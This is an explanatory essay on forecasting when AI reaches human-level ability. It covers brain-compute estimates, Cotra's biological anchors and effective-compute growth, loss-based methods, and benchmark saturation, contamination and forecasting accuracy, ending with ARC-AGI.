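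In *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I* (2015), the deep-learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated the brain's computation at 10²¹ FLOP/s, a million times Carlsmith's central figure, and concluded that runaway machine intelligence was unlikely this century. He thought earlier estimates had left out the computation done by dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals. Research in 2013 had shown that electrical spikes within dendrites are important for processing information. In his view, this dendritic processing makes a single neuron about as complex as a small image-recognition network. To get his total, he multiplied 86 billion neurons by 200 time steps a second, 10,000 synapses per neuron, 250 dendrite branches per neuron, and 25 combinations of recent time steps.

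Multiplying synapses by branches is hard to justify, because it counts a separate calculation for every pairing of the two, and most synapses are nowhere near a given branch. A model could process each synapse once and then add up the results branch by branch. That takes about 10,250 calculations instead of Dettmers's 2.5 million, which cuts his total by a factor of more than 100. Dettmers considered 10²¹ a minimum, since it ignores the proteins and genes that also alter how neurons behave. Including these would raise the requirement only if a machine had to reproduce them to do the same tasks. A machine can do the same sums as a pocket calculator without simulating every electron in it, which would take vastly more arithmetic.

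Dettmers's doubts about hardware are better supported when they concern memory. Carlsmith assumed that a computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough to keep its processors busy, which is often untrue. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers argued that moving data to and from memory limits progress towards AGI, while Dan Fu of the chip-software group at Together AI thought current hardware still had a great deal of unused performance.

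### When the hardware arrived

The hardware forecasts can be scored without settling what the brain needs:

| Forecast | Operations per second | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, late 1970s: a supercomputer in about 20 years | 10¹² | Reached by 1998 |
| Moravec, 1988: a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 | 10¹³ | By 2020 a chip at about that price was ten times faster |
| Moravec, 1998: supercomputers within a decade | 10¹⁴ | IBM's Blue Gene/L, 2005 |
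| Moravec, 1998: a $1,000 computer in the 2020s | 10¹⁴ | Roughly met by graphics cards from 2022 |
| Kurzweil, 2005: supercomputers by the early 2010s | 10¹⁶ | Japan's K computer, 2011 |
| Kurzweil, 2005: a $1,000 computer around 2023 | 10¹⁶ | About a hundred times too slow |

Moravec's forecast did very well, although the graphics cards reach 10¹⁴ only in low-precision arithmetic on large grids of numbers. Neural networks need that kind of arithmetic, but Moravec had general-purpose computing in mind. Kurzweil was right about supercomputers but too optimistic about prices, even by the generous standard of graphics cards. His 2008 forecast, which predicted twice the speed three years sooner, missed by more. A hundredfold error amounts to nearly seven years if computing per dollar doubles every year, and about thirteen if it doubles every two years.

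Computers had already passed Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second when he published it. In 2008, IBM's Roadrunner, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, became the first supercomputer to sustain that rate. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, reaches about the same rate on a single chip, though in lower-precision arithmetic.

In 2008 no program could hold an open-ended conversation or reliably name the objects in ordinary photographs. In 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could converse on almost any subject, though robots still could not fold laundry as well as a shop worker. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for human-level ability, the world had powerful enough hardware throughout those 14 years, but nobody knew how to use it to reach that level.

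In 1998, Moravec expected supercomputers to pass the brain in computing power first but to still be used for physics, because AI researchers could not afford them. On his account, the date that matters is when that much power becomes cheap, and the early 2020s fit that rather well. But the match is partly luck. OpenAI trained ChatGPT on thousands of chips together, so the date when a single chip or a $1,000 graphics card caught up with an estimate of the brain had little to do with the result.

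### Does ability follow hardware?

The usual objection is that a fast computer can't match human abilities without the right software. Moravec, Kurzweil and Carlsmith all agreed. Kurzweil called processing power "necessary but not sufficient" and gave a separate date for the software, 2029. In Edge's *The Singularity* he acknowledged that the software was the more controversial part of his forecast. Carlsmith qualified his conclusion with "given the right software" and warned that creating that software could be extremely difficult. Conceding the need for software answers the charge of naivety, but it also makes the endpoint very hard to refute, because anyone can blame missing software when a fast enough machine fails to show human-level ability.

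Moravec also made a stronger claim, that AI improves at about the pace at which researchers get faster machines. He pointed out that the computers available to AI programs had stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, even as general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold. Researchers had moved to cheaper machines instead of faster ones, and progress had stalled. Once the power available to AI programs began doubling yearly in the 1990s, programs started to read text, recognise speech and drive cars. Hanson replied that Moravec had drawn his evidence from fields such as vision and chess, which many AI researchers had avoided because they needed so much computing. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were held back by a lack of knowledge, which faster machines might not help to solve.

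Hanson also asked whether funders should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest if computing power was what mattered. In Moravec's example, a thousand researchers with ordinary computers that doubled in power every year would have enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with the same total budget would have enough in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error. He still called computer power "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the time, but conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if the machines suddenly improved.

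The next two decades mostly favoured Moravec's view. Even Dettmers, who rejected the brain estimates, wrote that sound ideas from the 1990s had not been workable on slow computers and that progress became rapid once researchers had graphics chips. Much of the knowledge that Hanson's colleagues had expected to write in by hand came from training, in which a computer adjusts a network's parameters over a huge number of examples. This supports the claim that hardware determines how fast AI progresses, but not the claim that computers reach human-level ability at 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵ operations per second.

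The comparison with a working brain also leaves out the computation needed for training. One image classifier that Carlsmith cites takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. A computer fast enough to run a human-level system could therefore be far too slow to train one. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, used his figure for running such a system as an input to an estimate of the computation needed to train it.

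## Estimating the training compute a human-level system would need

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a system. It is an amount, unlike a brain's FLOP/s, which is a rate. Developers can count it fairly accurately, and by 2020 it had been growing by orders of magnitude for years. But forecasters have to estimate how much a human-level system would need, because nobody has trained one.

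The best-known attempt is Cotra's (2020) draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, a term Karnofsky had introduced, and Cotra took it to mean AI that makes the economy grow about ten times as fast. She estimated how much computation it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a single model whose copies would have that effect, and then estimated when a developer could afford it.

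### The six anchors

Cotra treated the brain as proof that a finite amount of computation can produce general intelligence. But the brain's "training" could mean one person's upbringing or the whole of evolution, and she estimated that evolution took 10¹⁷ times as much computation. She made six estimates of the training compute needed, which she called anchors, and gave each a probability.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. Cotra started from Carlsmith's central estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. She multiplied this by the time a person needs to reach peak productivity, perhaps a billion seconds (32 years), to get 10²⁴ FLOP. She then multiplied by a thousand, mainly because machines need much more training than people. For example, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on about a hundred human lifetimes of reading and was still much less useful than a person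 in almost any job involving language.

At the other extreme, the evolution anchor counts the computation in every animal brain since the first neurons appeared, about 10¹⁶ seconds ago. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was as simple as a nematode worm, with a nervous system performing about 10,000 FLOP/s, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. She had spent less time on this anchor than on any other, and thought researchers could probably do better than evolution, because its populations were larger than necessary and its feedback was very noisy. By her estimate, training AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, took less computation than these animals' brains performed in one second.

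Three more anchors start from the size of the brain and use the way neural networks learn to work out how much training a network of that size would need:

**training FLOP = F × H × (1,700 × P^0.8)**

F is the computation the model performs in one "subjective second", the time it takes to process what a person would process in a second. Cotra estimated it at 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain, because she assumed engineers' designs would be somewhat less efficient than nature's. P is the number of parameters, about 3×10¹⁴, and the expression in brackets is the number of training examples a model of that size needs. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost immediately, whereas a decision to sell a company may take years to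 judge.

Cotra applied the formula to a hypothetical model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person can. She guessed that it would need 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, and that it would take an hour to learn each game. The formula gives about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost $200 million in 2020. On this account, nobody had built such a model because that was far too much to spend on getting good at video games.

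The horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. Evolution had selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years, so training might need examples just as long. But shorter examples could be enough if people rewarded behaviour that they expected to have good results later, or if a model strung together short steps of reasoning or applied skills it had learned on short problems to longer ones. Cotra could not choose between horizons of seconds and years, so she made separate estimates for short, medium and long ones.

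The genome anchor also assumes horizons of a year or more, but it assumes a model with only about 750 million parameters, one for each byte in the human genome. Cotra was sceptical because the same reasoning implies that a model that quickly learns new games would have cost only a few million dollars, and nobody had managed to make one.

| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
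| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3×10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (centred on one year) | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | none given | 10% |

The lifetime figure is 10²⁸ instead of 10²⁷ because Cotra ruled out amounts of computation that developers had already used and gave less weight to amounts they could easily have afforded. She argued that if a transformative model could be trained that cheaply, some company would probably have trained one.

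Later accounts give some of these numbers differently. The research group Epoch AI swapped the weights of the short and long horizons in its 2022 summary. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives the compute for evolution as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure.

### From a requirement to a date

To turn these amounts into dates, Cotra forecast the growth of what later writers call effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the same result with half the FLOP, each FLOP counts as two. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years up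 to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Together, these rates multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year after 2025.

In Cotra's model, the probability that someone could afford to train transformative AI was 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040.

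### The growth rate was too low

Scott Alexander, who wrote the Astral Codex Ten review, thinks Cotra was right about nearly everything except the date. She had assumed that AI would improve mainly through larger training runs and that the improvement would be smooth enough to measure, and he judges both assumptions correct. He attributes the error in the date to an underestimate of how fast effective compute would grow. He cites John Crox's 2025 report card on a later version of the model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. Crox replaced the model's growth assumptions with Epoch's figures for recent years and Epoch's projections from company plans. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

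Most of the error came from algorithms. The forecasters had expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it tripled each year. That accounts for a factor of 2.3 in a total error of about 3. The rest came from physical computation, partly because the model did not include the growing length of training runs. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices, which is impressive given the size of the data-centre boom.

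The table below illustrates the effect on a forecast with ten orders of magnitude to go:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Orders gained per year | Wait for ten orders |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Cotra's assumptions after 2025) | 0.40 | 25 years |
| 3.6-fold (the expectation Alexander reports) | 0.56 | 18 years |
| 10.7-fold (Epoch's figures) | 1.03 | 10 years |

The same arithmetic roughly reproduces Cotra's date. The largest training runs of 2020 used about 10²³ FLOP, which is 11.5 orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon anchor. If effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year until 2025 and 2.5-fold a year after that, it would reach the anchor in about 2047. If it grew 10.7-fold a year from 2020, it would get there in 2031. Crox reran Davidson's full model with Epoch's growth rates and got AGI in 2030.

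Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other major component of her report. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained a series of image classifiers until each matched AlexNet, the best system of 2012. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, while nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative task. Such a task might also need advances in several fields at once.

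The adjustment went in the wrong direction, though the argument for it was reasonable. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching a 2012 image classifier had become an easy task. Even if Cotra had used the 16-month figure unchanged, her estimate of efficiency growth would have been about 70% a year, far short of tripling.

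This evidence tests the predicted growth rate of effective compute, but not the estimate of how much a human-level system would need. Alexander calls Cotra's date about twenty years too late, but AGI did not exist when he wrote, so he was comparing her forecast with newer ones, which ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Crox's date of 2030 still depends on the assumption that some fixed amount of effective compute is enough. If the true requirement is closer to the evolution anchor, correcting only the growth rate gives a date that is much too early.

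### What passing the lifetime anchor shows

The lifetime anchor, the lowest, is the only one that training runs have clearly passed. In 2022 Google trained PaLM, a language model, with about 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice what Cotra estimated a human brain performs in its first 32 years. PaLM did not transform the economy, which is good evidence against the literal version of the anchor, in which a machine learns as much from each operation as a child does. The evidence is weaker if the brain computes faster than Cotra assumed. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range for modelling the brain's mechanisms, the same 32 years take about 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 40 times what PaLM used.

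Cotra never defended the literal version of this anchor. She thought that, if the anchor was the right guide, a thousand times more computation had about an even chance of being enough with 2020 methods. Her adjustment for cheap training runs then raised the median to 10²⁸. At Epoch's growth rate, effective compute would have passed 10²⁷ in 2024 and 10²⁸ in 2025, and by December 2026 no model had made the economy grow ten times as fast. This is only weak evidence against her forecast. Half of the anchor's probability lay above the median, so passing it should cut the weight on this anchor only from 5% to about 2.6%. Forecasters therefore learned much more in the early 2020s about how quickly effective compute can grow than about how much is needed.

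Alexander goes further and treats the short-horizon anchor as ruled out too, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and, on the time-horizon measure of the evaluation group METR, many that take hours, without having reached AGI. But METR's horizon is the length of the tasks a finished system can complete, whereas Cotra's is the length of experience behind each training example. If a model trained to predict the next word can do hours of work, that is evidence for the short-horizon view, because skills learned from short examples have carried over to longer tasks. By the same growth arithmetic, effective compute at the end of 2026 was also still less than a tenth of this anchor's median of 10³¹.

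### Arguments about the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI risk, thought the whole approach was flawed because he distrusted the anchors and expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. An engineer in 1900 could not have built an aeroplane by spending more on existing methods, though engineers built one soon afterwards. Yudkowsky similarly asked whether anyone could build a program that played Go at professional level with the methods of 2006 and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power. His challenge is included in *Bio Anchors*, a page of extracts from an earlier review by Alexander.

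Yudkowsky's first objection is that Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress may be too low. At roughly that rate, a decade of progress is equivalent to about 10 to 30 times more computing power. If 2006 methods would have fallen far short of AlphaGo even with 16 times its computing power, progress may have been faster than that. At a tripling every year, a decade is equivalent to nearly 60,000 times more. His deeper objection is that no amount of computation would have been enough for the 2006 methods, which would make "effective compute" a misleading name for what researchers discovered. The first objection has turned out to be right, while the second has so far not been needed to explain progress since 2020. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander counts only one sharp change of trend after Cotra's forecast, in 2024, when developers began letting models spend more computation on each answer. He does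 not think it was the kind of revolution Yudkowsky had in mind.

Yudkowsky had also argued that Cotra's date was too late even if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, because researchers would look for better ones and probably find them sooner. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date, even though existing methods succeeded early instead of being replaced by better ones.

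Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defended a more modest reading of the report on his blog, Cold Takes. He pointed out that if models keep growing and becoming more efficient at the rates Cotra assumed, even the largest amounts of compute in her range will probably become affordable this century. Someone who doesn't put much trust in any single anchor can still conclude that a date within the century is plausible. This defence holds up fairly well, since faster growth strengthens it, but it lacks the precision that made the report so widely cited.

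A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, argued that Cotra's elaborate forecast mostly restated one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, someone will eventually be able to afford any amount of it, even enough to rerun evolution. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions and that Cotra's was still useful because it estimated when the computation would be available. The blogger also mentioned briefly that the forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper about image classifiers, which was a more accurate criticism than the main objection.

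Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, thought the model was overconfident because Cotra had given the training requirement a very wide range but used single values for the rates at which prices fell and algorithms improved. She also published conservative and aggressive versions and a spreadsheet that let readers change the rates, but her main forecast still gave less than a 10% chance to the early dates that many forecasters now consider most likely.

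Hobbhahn's criticism is important because an error in the growth rate can matter more than the choice of anchor. The medians for short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes 18 years to close at 2.5-fold growth a year. Raising the rate to 10.7-fold also brings the medium-horizon anchor forward by 18 years. Alexander's conclusion that the choice of horizon made little difference holds only at the faster rate, where the gap takes under seven years to close.

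### The distance from useful to complete

Cotra's model has only one threshold. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy added an earlier one, the point at which AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organisations could complete it within a year if they tried. Davidson's best guess was that going from 20% to 100% would take four orders of magnitude more effective compute, and he thought anything from one to eight was plausible.

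Davidson first divided the gap in effective compute by its expected yearly growth, as Cotra had. He expected effective compute to grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and 0.4 later, once developers were already using a large share of the world's AI chips for the biggest training runs. At an average of 0.5, four orders of magnitude take eight years. A more careful treatment of bottlenecks raised the estimate to twelve years. He then assumed that AI systems would take over part of the research on chips and algorithms as they improved, which cut the estimate to five years. Finally, he ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The median estimate was about three years, with one run in ten giving less than ten months and one in ten giving more than twelve years.

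The same feedback also brought forward the forecast date of AGI, which Davidson defined as AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He kept Cotra's training requirements but allowed for higher spending and for AI helping with research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. At Epoch's growth rate, effective compute would grow by four orders of magnitude in just under four years, even without any help from AI. A forecaster who accepts both that rate and the four-order gap should expect AI to go from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing nearly all of it in that time.

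Davidson based the estimate of four orders of magnitude on biology and on how quickly existing systems had improved as they grew, and he called both kinds of evidence weak. Machines may also be unusually good at some tasks and unusually bad at others, in which case they could reach 20% early and then take much longer over the rest. Testing the estimate would require knowing when AI passed each percentage. Davidson could only infer that AI was below 1% from the size of its market, which was then perhaps $10 billion to $100 billion a year. He estimated that AI able to automate 20% would be worth about $10 trillion a year if companies used it wherever it was profitable.

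### Estimating the requirement from prediction error

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed a way to estimate the required compute without reference to the brain. Their "Direct Approach" uses a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Loss falls predictably as training compute grows, so researchers can fit a curve to it. The curve levels off at a floor above zero, because even a perfect model could not predict exactly what a person will write next.

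The distance between a model's loss and this floor determines how much human-written text an ideal judge must read to be confident that the model didn't write it. This judge knows exactly how often people, and the model, would produce any given text. On average, each token adds evidence equal to the distance, D, measured in natural-logarithm units. A judge who starts with even odds therefore needs about 4.6 ÷ D tokens to reach odds of 99 to 1. That is 460 tokens, or about a page, if D is 0.01, and 9,200 tokens, roughly the length of a scientific paper, if D is 0.0005.

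Barnett and Besiroglu reasoned that a model could do a scientist's written work if even a very good judge could not tell its papers from the scientist's. The forecaster chooses a length of text, finds the loss at which the model's writing would pass for human over that length, and uses a scaling law to estimate the compute needed to reach that loss. The method also adjusts for real judges being less perceptive than an ideal one. Passing for human over a longer text requires a lower loss. Under the scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022, cutting the gap between the model's loss and the lowest achievable loss to a tenth takes roughly three million times as much compute.

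The result is best understood as an upper limit, because a system can be very useful long before it imitates people perfectly. The floor is also an extrapolation, and when D is small, a slight error in the floor changes the answer a great deal. *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a survey of such forecasts, classes both this method and Cotra's as models that depend on the scaling hypothesis, the view that larger models with more computation and data will keep improving until they reach human-level ability. The Direct Approach replaces the biological guesswork with measurements, but it still assumes that a system that predicts text well enough can do the work.

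### OpenAI's loss record

Companies rarely published the loss of their best models, so for several years outsiders could not apply such methods to them. In November 2026 OpenAI released the log-perplexity, another name for this kind of loss, of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. It had tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. A model with a perplexity of four is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

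According to passages quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted companies to use the measure for shared safety standards. One advantage of loss over training compute is that it also falls when algorithms improve, and Cotra's forecast was most wrong about algorithms.

Cotra, who had since joined METR, and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. The estimate excludes an unreleased internal model, so it depends on a handful of releases within a single year.

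The change of pace may have a fairly ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for about two years to scale up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The company then fixed its problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and used computing power it already had. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, progress since 2022 has been closer to a steady trend with a delay in the middle, and extrapolating from the fast period would greatly overestimate future progress. gw does not claim to have proved this but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. A few more releases should help test it, because a one-time catch-up would not sustain the faster pace.

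Loss also misses a growing part of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who published his company's loss curve in December, calls loss an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but points out that it does not depend on this second stage. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

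The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when loss began falling much faster but two capability indexes stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a tentative explanation that METR offered on 5 December. Models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so one that predicts text better may have a smaller lead when it has room to work through a problem. The hypothesis appeared in a research note that had gone through less review than METR's usual reports.

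A forecaster cannot get a date for human-level AI by extrapolating OpenAI's record, because the record gives a present value and two very different growth rates but not the loss at which a model could do human work. Barnett and Besiroglu's method could supply that loss for a model that only predicts text. For a model also trained with reinforcement learning, the necessary loss would be higher by an amount that nobody has measured, and it would keep changing as developers got better at reinforcement learning.

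## Benchmark scores and what happens when they run out

OpenAI's loss record has no endpoint. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, comes with one, because people can take the same test. Researchers give the problems to some people and to the best AI system, and subtract:

**gap = human baseline − best AI score**

If AI gains a steady number of points each year, the time until it matches people is the gap between the human and AI scores divided by that number. Researchers can measure both scores directly, unlike the computation used by evolution. But this estimate depends heavily on which people take the test and on what happens as scores approach 100%.

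### Three tests from launch to replacement

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from astronomy to international law. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) reports that scores rose from GPT-3's 43.9% in 2020, when guessing would have earned 25%, to GPT-4's 86.4% in 2023. Later gains were small. GPT-4o scored 88.7% in 2024, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% a year later. Researchers call MMLU saturated because the leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, which is too close to rank them, and companies have stopped reporting the results.

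"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" estimated that experts in each subject would score 89.8% on its test, MMLU. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 3.4 points lower. GPT models took two years to close that gap, though at their average pace since GPT-3, about 17 points a year, they would have closed it in about ten weeks. Progress slows near the top of a test because the remaining questions are mostly the hardest ones and the faulty ones.

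SWE-bench Verified did not last as long. It consists of 500 problems that users of open-source software reported on GitHub, and the AI has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. When OpenAI published it in August 2024, GPT-4o could solve about a third of the problems. By the end of 2025, the best score was 81%. OpenAI dropped it in February 2026, saying that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions, and recommended a harder set, SWE-bench Pro. Nobody had measured how well people would do under the same conditions, but the implied endpoint was 100%, since a programmer had already fixed each problem.

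MMLU's lead author, Dan Hendrycks, also worked on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions written by specialists. Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025 and found that the best system scored 8%. Scores started low partly by design, because the exam included only questions that leading models of the time got wrong. Lee gives a score of 44.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 in April 2026, and in November Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which was allowed to use tools. The exam's makers have since issued a refined version, HLE-Diamond, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in October.

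| Benchmark | Best score at launch | Human score | Later scores | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (2020) | 43.9% | 34.5% for crowd workers, 89.8% estimated for experts | 88–93% since 2024 | Humanity's Last Exam |
| SWE-bench Verified (2024) | 33% | None | 81% at the end of 2025 | SWE-bench Pro |
| Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | 8% | None for the whole exam | 74.2% with tools in November 2026 | HLE-Diamond |

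Replacing a benchmark also interrupts the record of progress. Humanity's Last Exam is clearly harder than MMLU, but as Lee points out, there is no obvious way to say how much harder, so progress on one can't be added to progress on the other. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is an attempt to combine scores from different benchmarks into one scale.

### Leaked questions, wrong answers and the choice of people

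Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the test questions or close copies of them, so that it can remember an answer instead of working it out. This makes the gap between AI and human ability look smaller than it is. SWE-bench Verified was especially vulnerable because its problems and the programmers' fixes were already on the public internet, where AI developers collect much of their training data.

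Mistakes in the answer key have the opposite effect, and they matter more as scores rise. About 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, according to Lee, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. When GPT-4o scored 88.7%, faulty questions could account for more than half of its missing points. Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10% of SWE-bench Verified problems are faulty. If models failed all of those, the faulty problems, rather than a lack of programming ability, accounted for between a quarter and a half of the 19 points still missing at a score of 81%.

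The choice of people to test can matter more than either. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5% on MMLU, and GPT-3 was already nine points ahead of them in 2020. GPT models did not pass the 89.8% estimated for experts until 2025. The crowd workers are closer to the "typical human" in Müller and Bostrom's definition of human-level AI, while the expert figure describes a panel of specialists that no individual could match across every subject. A forecaster who doesn't specify which baseline is the endpoint can be five years off for that reason alone.

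### How well people forecast the scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, offered prizes for forecasts of several benchmark scores. One was MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025. Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, scored 50.3% in June 2022, three years earlier than forecast. The forecasters also underestimated the score on MMLU, predicting 57.1% when the result was 67.5%, but they came within four points on two computer-vision benchmarks.

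A larger survey, run by the website AI Digest, asked 421 people to predict scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. Some weeks after the survey opened, the organisers updated the starting scores to include those of OpenAI's o3, so earlier and later respondents worked from different figures.

| Benchmark | Starting score (with o3) | Median forecast | Result |
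|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |

These forecasts were much more accurate than the ones from 2021. They were about right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but they somewhat overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated it on OSWorld and Cybench. Epoch AI originally counted the OSWorld forecast as fairly close, but a later correction raised the actual result by six points. On Cybench, some respondents had ignored the existing trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high cybersecurity scores because these would draw scrutiny. The FrontierMath forecast looks less remarkable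 for respondents who already knew about o3, since they were predicting a rise to 40% from 24% rather than from 2%.

AI Digest recruited the respondents mainly through its newsletter and social media, so they were not a representative sample. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They predicted the benchmark scores about as well as the respondents who expected this later. Someone who doubts that the scores mean much can expect them to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is decades away. Accurate benchmark forecasts therefore do little to settle the disagreement over when human-level AI will arrive.

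A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches the level that human experts reached, and AI had reached it by the end of 2025, at least on the five of the seven problems that were evaluated. Epoch AI did not conclude that AI could take over AI research, because the problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while real research can involve millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. The respondents who predicted the RE-Bench result almost exactly also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year, but the figure was $30.4 billion.

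### A test of learning instead of knowledge

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, thought benchmarks had a more basic problem than leaks and bad answer keys. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that a developer who knows the task in advance can reach almost any level of skill, either with unlimited training data or by building the necessary knowledge into the system, so high skill need not show any intelligence. He defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it needed, and how far the tasks differed from that experience. AlphaGo rates lower by this definition because it played a hundred million practice games.

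A fair comparison with people then requires tasks that neither side has prepared for. Chollet restricted his test to what psychologists call core knowledge, the assumptions that people seem to be born with. These assumptions are that objects hold together and don't vanish, that some things act on purpose, that small numbers can be counted, and that shapes have an inside and an outside. The test uses no language or learned symbols. It became known as ARC-AGI, after the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus.

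Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle with only two examples. In each, the first grid contains short red lines, and the second also has a light-blue diamond around each line, with the line as its axis of symmetry. The solver then gets a new grid of red lines and has to draw the diamonds. It has two attempts, and an attempt with even one wrong cell earns no credit.

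### Three versions and their scores

A person needs about 30 seconds for a typical puzzle from the first version, but for five years AI made little progress on these puzzles. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), Chollet recalled that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Then o3, which could reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Vahdati and colleagues put the cost of o3 at about $4,500 a puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at about $12 a puzzle, though much of the saving came from running fewer attempts in parallel.

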